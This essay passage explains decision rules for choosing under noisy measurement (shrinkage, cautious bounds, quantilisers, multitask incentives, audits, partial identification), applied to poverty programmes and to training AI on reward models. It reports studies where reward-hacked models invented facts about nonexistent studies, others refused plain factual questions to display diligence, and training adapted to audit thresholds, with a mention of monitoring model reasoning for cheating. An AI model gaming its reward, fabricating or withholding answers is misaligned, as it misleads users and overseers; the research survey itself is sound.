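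*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) tested a version of shrinkage in simulations and on real evaluations at Meta. It reduced bias more than existing methods and gave more reliable intervals, even when the data violated many of its assumptions.

But the government has to know how much the true effects vary. If it believed their standard deviation was 4 when it was actually 2, it would expect about 9.9 from a programme that delivers 6.6. The calculation also assumes that large errors are rare and unrelated to the true effects. Training a language model against a reward model can break that assumption.

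Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the gain from training on a reward model's score is real. They trained small language models on general requests, with that score as the only reward, and used the average score from two larger reward models as the measure of true quality. By the end of training, 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in score was not matched by a gain in quality on this measure.

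The models learned different behaviours depending on which reward model scored them. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained against it invented facts about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97 to 100 per cent of probes. Another gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and the two kinds of model trained against it left 67 and 98 per cent of plain factual questions unanswered, often explaining how to look up the answer instead. True quality still rose at first and then levelled off without collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

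### Maximising a cautious lower bound

A cautious government ranks programmes by how well each would do if its estimate were too high. If every estimate is equally uncertain, the government subtracts the same amount from each and still picks the programme with the highest estimate, so caution can change the choice only when the uncertainties differ.

Suppose years of surveys show that an existing programme delivers 6 points. The imputed winner should deliver 6.6, but with a standard deviation of about 1.9, so one standard deviation below its estimate is 4.7. A cautious government keeps the existing programme. It gives up 0.6 points on average and avoids a 38 per cent chance of doing worse than now. This is worthwhile if a bad result would be a disaster, but not if it would merely be disappointing.

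Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried this on a language model with 3 billion parameters. The model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a reward model picked one. To estimate uncertainty, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the network predicted badly, the answer was probably unusual, so they subtracted a penalty from its score. They also tried picking answers by the penalty alone.

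| Accuracy with 512 answers (%) | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

When answers were selected using the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3 per cent and then fell as the number of answers to choose from grew. Caution prevented most of that drop. On the other two benchmarks, however, picking the most typical answer was more accurate than any method that used the reward model.

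All three benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so Yu and colleagues could tell that caution helped. They would also have needed those answers to choose the weight of the penalty. In one comparison on GSM8K, the score was 72.5 per cent with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0 per cent with a weight of 0.8. A developer working on advice about grief or careers would have no such answers to check against and would have to guess the weight.

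Developers can also estimate uncertainty from disagreement between several reward models. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining $K$ scores are limits or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

The formula gives the average score when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is very small. Suppose eight reward models give a reply 8 points and two give it 2. The average is 6.8, the lowest is 2, and $\beta=2$ gives 4.9. The paper is theoretical, and Hahami and colleagues stress that the method needs well-calibrated uncertainty. If all ten reward models give a flattering reply the same high score, the formula subtracts nothing from the average. Using only the lowest score can do worse than using the average when there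 are few reward models or they make similar errors.

Caution can also be unfair. Remote districts tend to have the worst data and so the widest intervals. A ministry that always maximises the lower bound would keep sending money to places that interviewers can reach easily, even when the need is greater elsewhere.

### Optimising mildly

A decision-maker can also avoid the very top of the ranking, where scores are most misleading. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes a formal version by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there. Her "quantiliser" starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might plausibly take. It ranks them by expected value and picks at random from the top share $q$. No action is then more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution, so picking from the top tenth gives at most ten times the base distribution's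 expected harm.

In the hundred-programme example, picking at random from the ten best-looking programmes delivers about 6.1, while picking the best-looking one delivers 6.6. So mild optimisation is slightly worse if the only problem is ordinary error. The comparison changes if the best-looking programme has a hidden cost that nobody measured, perhaps because it gets its results by pushing families to sell their land.

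| Hidden cost | Best-looking programme | Random choice from the top ten | Random choice from all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 5 points | 1.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 50 points | −43.4 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

The quantiliser is the best of the three when the hidden harm is moderate, between about half a point and 12 points. If the harm could be enormous, even a one-in-ten chance of it is too high, and the government should instead pick an ordinary programme at random.

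*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisers in three simple games with flawed rewards, such as points for leaning forward in a game about hopping forward. Quantilisers beat full optimisers in all three. They also clearly beat plain imitation of human players in the hopping game, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Carey also proved that the guarantee for quantilisers fails when the unmeasured part of the objective has no upper limit, because occasional large benefits could then mask unlimited harm in good demonstrations.

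Repeated choices weaken the guarantee, as MIRI acknowledges. A quantiliser that makes ten separate choices, each from the top tenth of actions, can make a harmful sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Somebody also has to choose that distribution. If ordinary officials often do harmful things, a system that stays close to their behaviour will sometimes do them too.

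Most developers use simpler methods, such as stopping training early or penalising drift from the original model. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, true quality peaked at step 370 of 600. Stopping there would have produced the best model, but a developer who couldn't measure true quality couldn't have known to do so.

### Why a flat wage can beat a bonus

Economists have a separate argument for weak optimisation. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) tries to explain why so many workers get a fixed wage even when their employers could measure some of their output and pay for it.

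One of their examples is a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care goes into the work. Suppose the builder is happy to work 40 hours a week without a bonus and finds an hour of careful work as tiring as an hour of rushing. On a flat wage, the builder doesn't mind how the hours are divided between speed and care, and will follow the owner's wishes. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, however small, the builder gains by spending every hour on speed. Any such bonus is therefore a mistake if a careless job is worth nothing to the owner.

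This holds even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it. The advice reverses when the tasks help each other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, schools have more reason to reward teachers for test scores.

A trained model meets some of these assumptions but not others:

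- **Tasks compete for limited effort.** This is partly true. A reply has limited length and training has a limited budget, but learning to write correct code may also make a model better at explaining code.
- **The agent does useful work without a bonus.** This is true of a model that has already learned from human text. The equivalent of a flat wage is to stop after it has learned to imitate good examples, before any reward for measured results.
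- **The agent has its own interests.** Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, note that a person has interests before taking the job, whereas an AI system gets its goals from its designer. They argue that conflict still appears once the stated reward differs from what the designer wanted. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result then applies without any assumption that the system dislikes work.
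- **The agent fills the gaps sensibly.** The builder's willingness to follow the owner's wishes does a lot of the work in the theory. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a person whose contract pays only for moving boxes with a robot rewarded only for that. The person walks around a vase in the way, because courts, customs and reputation supply terms that the contract left out. Language models have since learned a great deal about such customs, but training on a narrow reward can still teach them to ignore what they know.

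Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory directly to AI. They prove that if the reward drives part of a model's behaviour and the designer's real objective drives the rest, the model puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. They call this inevitable, but the loss can be small. Suppose a measured and an unmeasured quality matter equally, have the same diminishing returns as the clinic's vaccinations and treatments, and the reward drives half of the behaviour. Then 80 per cent of the effort goes to the measured quality, and the loss in true value is only about 5 per cent.

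With their method, a developer can compute how strongly a reward model responds to length, confidence or flattery before training anything on it, whereas an employer can't calculate exactly what a pay scheme encourages. The developer must still decide how much each quality should matter.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work by how easy it is to measure. One worker gets the measurable tasks and a strong bonus, and another gets the rest and a flat wage. A developer could similarly train one model hard to write code that passes tests, and use a separate, lightly trained model to judge whether the code is worth writing.

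### Keeping the objective uncertain and asking people

The rules so far assume that the objective is known and the measurement is uncertain, but the objective can also be uncertain. Suppose one programme raises consumption by 8 per cent and cuts debt by 2 per cent, and another raises consumption by 3 per cent and cuts debt by 7 per cent. If the government is equally unsure which of the two matters, both programmes are worth 5 on average. If it first asks people which matters, it can choose the better programme and get 8 or 7, an average of 7.5. Asking is worth 2.5 points, while more interviews to measure consumption would be worth nothing.

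Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats a written objective as evidence of what its author wanted in the situations the author had in mind. An official who wrote "raise consumption" while thinking about cash grants had not considered land sales. The instruction is therefore weak evidence that the official would accept a programme that raises consumption through land sales, and a system should avoid such a programme or ask the official first.

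In an assistance game, a person and an AI system share a goal that only the person knows at first, so the system has a reason to watch, ask and hold back. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant this way to help someone build a structure in Minecraft without being told the design. It argues that ordinary training on human approval discourages clarifying questions because it rewards the model for a single reply. It also argues that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, since success depends on the person's real goal, not their feedback.

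Questions take up people's time, so an assistant shouldn't ask about everything. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has a language model compare the expected benefit of a question with the burden on the user of reading it, answering it or getting the wrong help. The experiments use another language model to play the user.

The main objection is that people can only answer questions about what they know. Poor families can tell the government whether debt matters to them, but not which of 100 programmes would work best. A Minecraft player knows what the finished building should look like, but a user who wants a better life may not know what would improve it. The system also needs a model of how people answer. If it mistakes politeness for agreement, each answer can make it more confident in the wrong objective, until it stops asking.

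### Paying for better measurement first

In the hundred-programme example, surveying every programme raises the true effect of the chosen one from 6.6 to 8.5, a gain of almost 2 points. Suppose the programme reaches a million households that each consume US$1,000 of goods a year. One point is then worth US$10 million a year, so the survey is worth about US$20 million a year, much more than most surveys cost.

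The government could save most of that cost by using the imputed estimates, poor as they are, to decide which programmes to survey. If it surveyed only the ten that looked best and combined the results with the imputed estimates, the winner would deliver about 8.1. That is more than three quarters of the gain for a tenth of the survey work.

If the survey takes a year and the government funds nothing in the meantime, waiting is worthwhile in this example only if the programme then runs long enough to bring the total to more than about four and a half years. The government can avoid most of the loss from waiting by starting the programme that looks best now and switching later, if switching is cheap. A survey has no value for this decision if no plausible result would change it.

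Wang and colleagues tested how best to use a limited amount of checking in AI training. For a random share of replies, they replaced the reward model's score with the true quality score and penalised replies that the reward model had greatly overrated. They kept the expected penalty constant, so rarer audits carried larger penalties. Raising the share of audited replies from 2 to 20 per cent increased how often a judge preferred the model's replies by about 4 percentage points. Rare audits with severe penalties were barely better than no audits.

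Random audits also worked as well, per audit, as those aimed at suspicious replies. Under the targeted audits, the researchers found slightly more replies than expected just below the threshold that triggered an audit, an early sign that training had adapted to the rule. These results support steady random checking over an occasional large review. But the models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and each audit took only a call to another model, whereas a real audit might need a doctor or a visit to a family a year later.

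Money doesn't help when the results would come too late or the test itself would be too dangerous.

### Leaving the quantity out and protecting it

If nobody can measure a quantity, it may be better not to reward it at all. But the system may then sacrifice it, as happened to the clinic's uncounted treatments, so the people in charge have to protect it some other way. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe constraints as a substitute for rewards. They predict that an employer will restrict a bureaucrat's private business during working hours more than a salesperson's, because the salesperson's commission already keeps their attention on the job.

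Constraints can do surprisingly little harm when the measurements are bad. Suppose officials ban every programme that might encourage land sales, which removes 50 of the 100. If the banned programmes are no better than the others on average, the best surveyed programme delivers 8.2 instead of 8.5. With imputed estimates the loss is even smaller, from 6.6 to 6.4, because the government couldn't reliably find the best programme anyway. The loss is much larger if the ban happens to remove the programmes that work.

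Some of the best evidence for leaving a quantity out of the training objective comes from Google's experiments on cheating, where a model's written reasoning was a better way to detect cheating when training did not optimise that reasoning.

Constraints still have to be written down, and a system may follow the wording of a constraint while defeating its purpose. For example, a ban on land sales might lead it to favour programmes that encourage 99-year leases. People can handle cases that nobody foresaw, but only if they have time and real alternatives. A minister who sees a single recommendation five minutes before a meeting will probably approve it. The system should instead present several acceptable programmes and state what it left out of the ranking.

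### When the evidence gives only a range

The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should work out what the data alone imply, even if the answer is only a range, before they fill in missing values. Economists call this partial identification.

Suppose interviewers ask recipients of three of the hundred programmes whether they are better off, but can't find everyone. The lowest possible share assumes that everybody they missed is no better off, and the highest assumes that everybody they missed is:

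| Programme | Recipients found | Better off among those found | Possible share of all recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grants | 80% | 60% | 48–68% |
| Livestock | 50% | 70% | 35–85% |
| Job training | 90% | 30% | 27–37% |

Job training is certainly worse than cash grants, so the government can drop it. But the ranges for cash and livestock overlap, and interviewing more people who are easy to find won't settle which is better.

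An assumption can narrow the ranges. If the people whom interviewers missed differ from the others by at most 20 percentage points, cash grants helped 56 to 64 per cent and livestock helped 60 to 80 per cent, so the ranges still overlap. If the limit is 10 points, the ranges are 58 to 62 and 65 to 75, and livestock helped a larger share. The choice therefore depends on which limit one accepts, and a single imputed figure for each programme would have hidden this. Manski argues more generally that stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe them. Dell and Rambachan see a similar logic in checks of construct validity, since no single check proves a measure right but each rules out some candidates.

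When the ranges don't show which option is best, a system should report that and remove only the options that are certainly worse. It can then look for the cheapest observation that would distinguish between the rest, such as tracing 50 of the missing livestock recipients. If the government has to act before then, the choice depends on what it wants to avoid. Cash has the better worst case, at 48 per cent against 35 for livestock, but livestock has the smaller maximum regret, at 33 points against 37. Maximum regret is the largest amount by which the other option could turn out better. Giving each programme to half the districts cuts it to 18.5 points and also produces new evidence.

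AI developers can do the same with two versions of an assistant, keeping both in use for a while, or keeping the older one if a change would be hard to undo. Picking the version with the higher midpoint would be arbitrary, though on a leaderboard the gap between midpoints would look as precise as a real difference.

### Matching the rule to the gap

The four kinds of missing measurement call for different rules:

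| What is missing | Rules to try first | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed definition | Ask people, and protect what they disagree about with constraints | Measuring one side's definition very precisely |
| A method | Leave the quantity out and protect it, and optimise related measures only mildly | Subtracting an "uncertainty" that nobody knows how to estimate |
| Data | Pay for a survey, starting with the most promising options, and shrink the estimates until it arrives | Choosing the highest raw score |
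| Results in time, or without danger | Take small reversible steps, rank options by a cautious bound, and leave irreversible decisions to people | Treating the lack of bad results so far as evidence of safety |

Manheim (2023) warns in *Building less-flawed metrics* that a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than doing nothing. When people disagree about a definition, averaging their views into one score risks producing such a metric. Manheim suggests looking instead for a solution that everybody finds acceptable, even if nobody thinks it is the best. This is reasonable for a committee choosing a poverty programme but harder for a training algorithm, which needs a rule for when to stop.

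The cash programme mostly needs a survey. The company with an assistant should ask users what they want from it, treat clicks as a weak signal at most, and regularly follow up with a random sample of users. It should also set fixed rules against the worst harms, such as encouraging someone to stop taking prescribed medicine, because waiting for wellbeing data in those cases would be indefensible.

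Alignment has several of these gaps at once, and the rules work less well for it. Shrinkage needs a track record of comparable systems. Asking people can reveal what they value, but not what a model would secretly do. A truly cautious lower bound on a very capable model may include catastrophe, and the rule then forbids every release until researchers can rule catastrophe out. Some people think this is right. A developer who disagrees is relying on an assumption that narrows the range, and should have to state it before the release.
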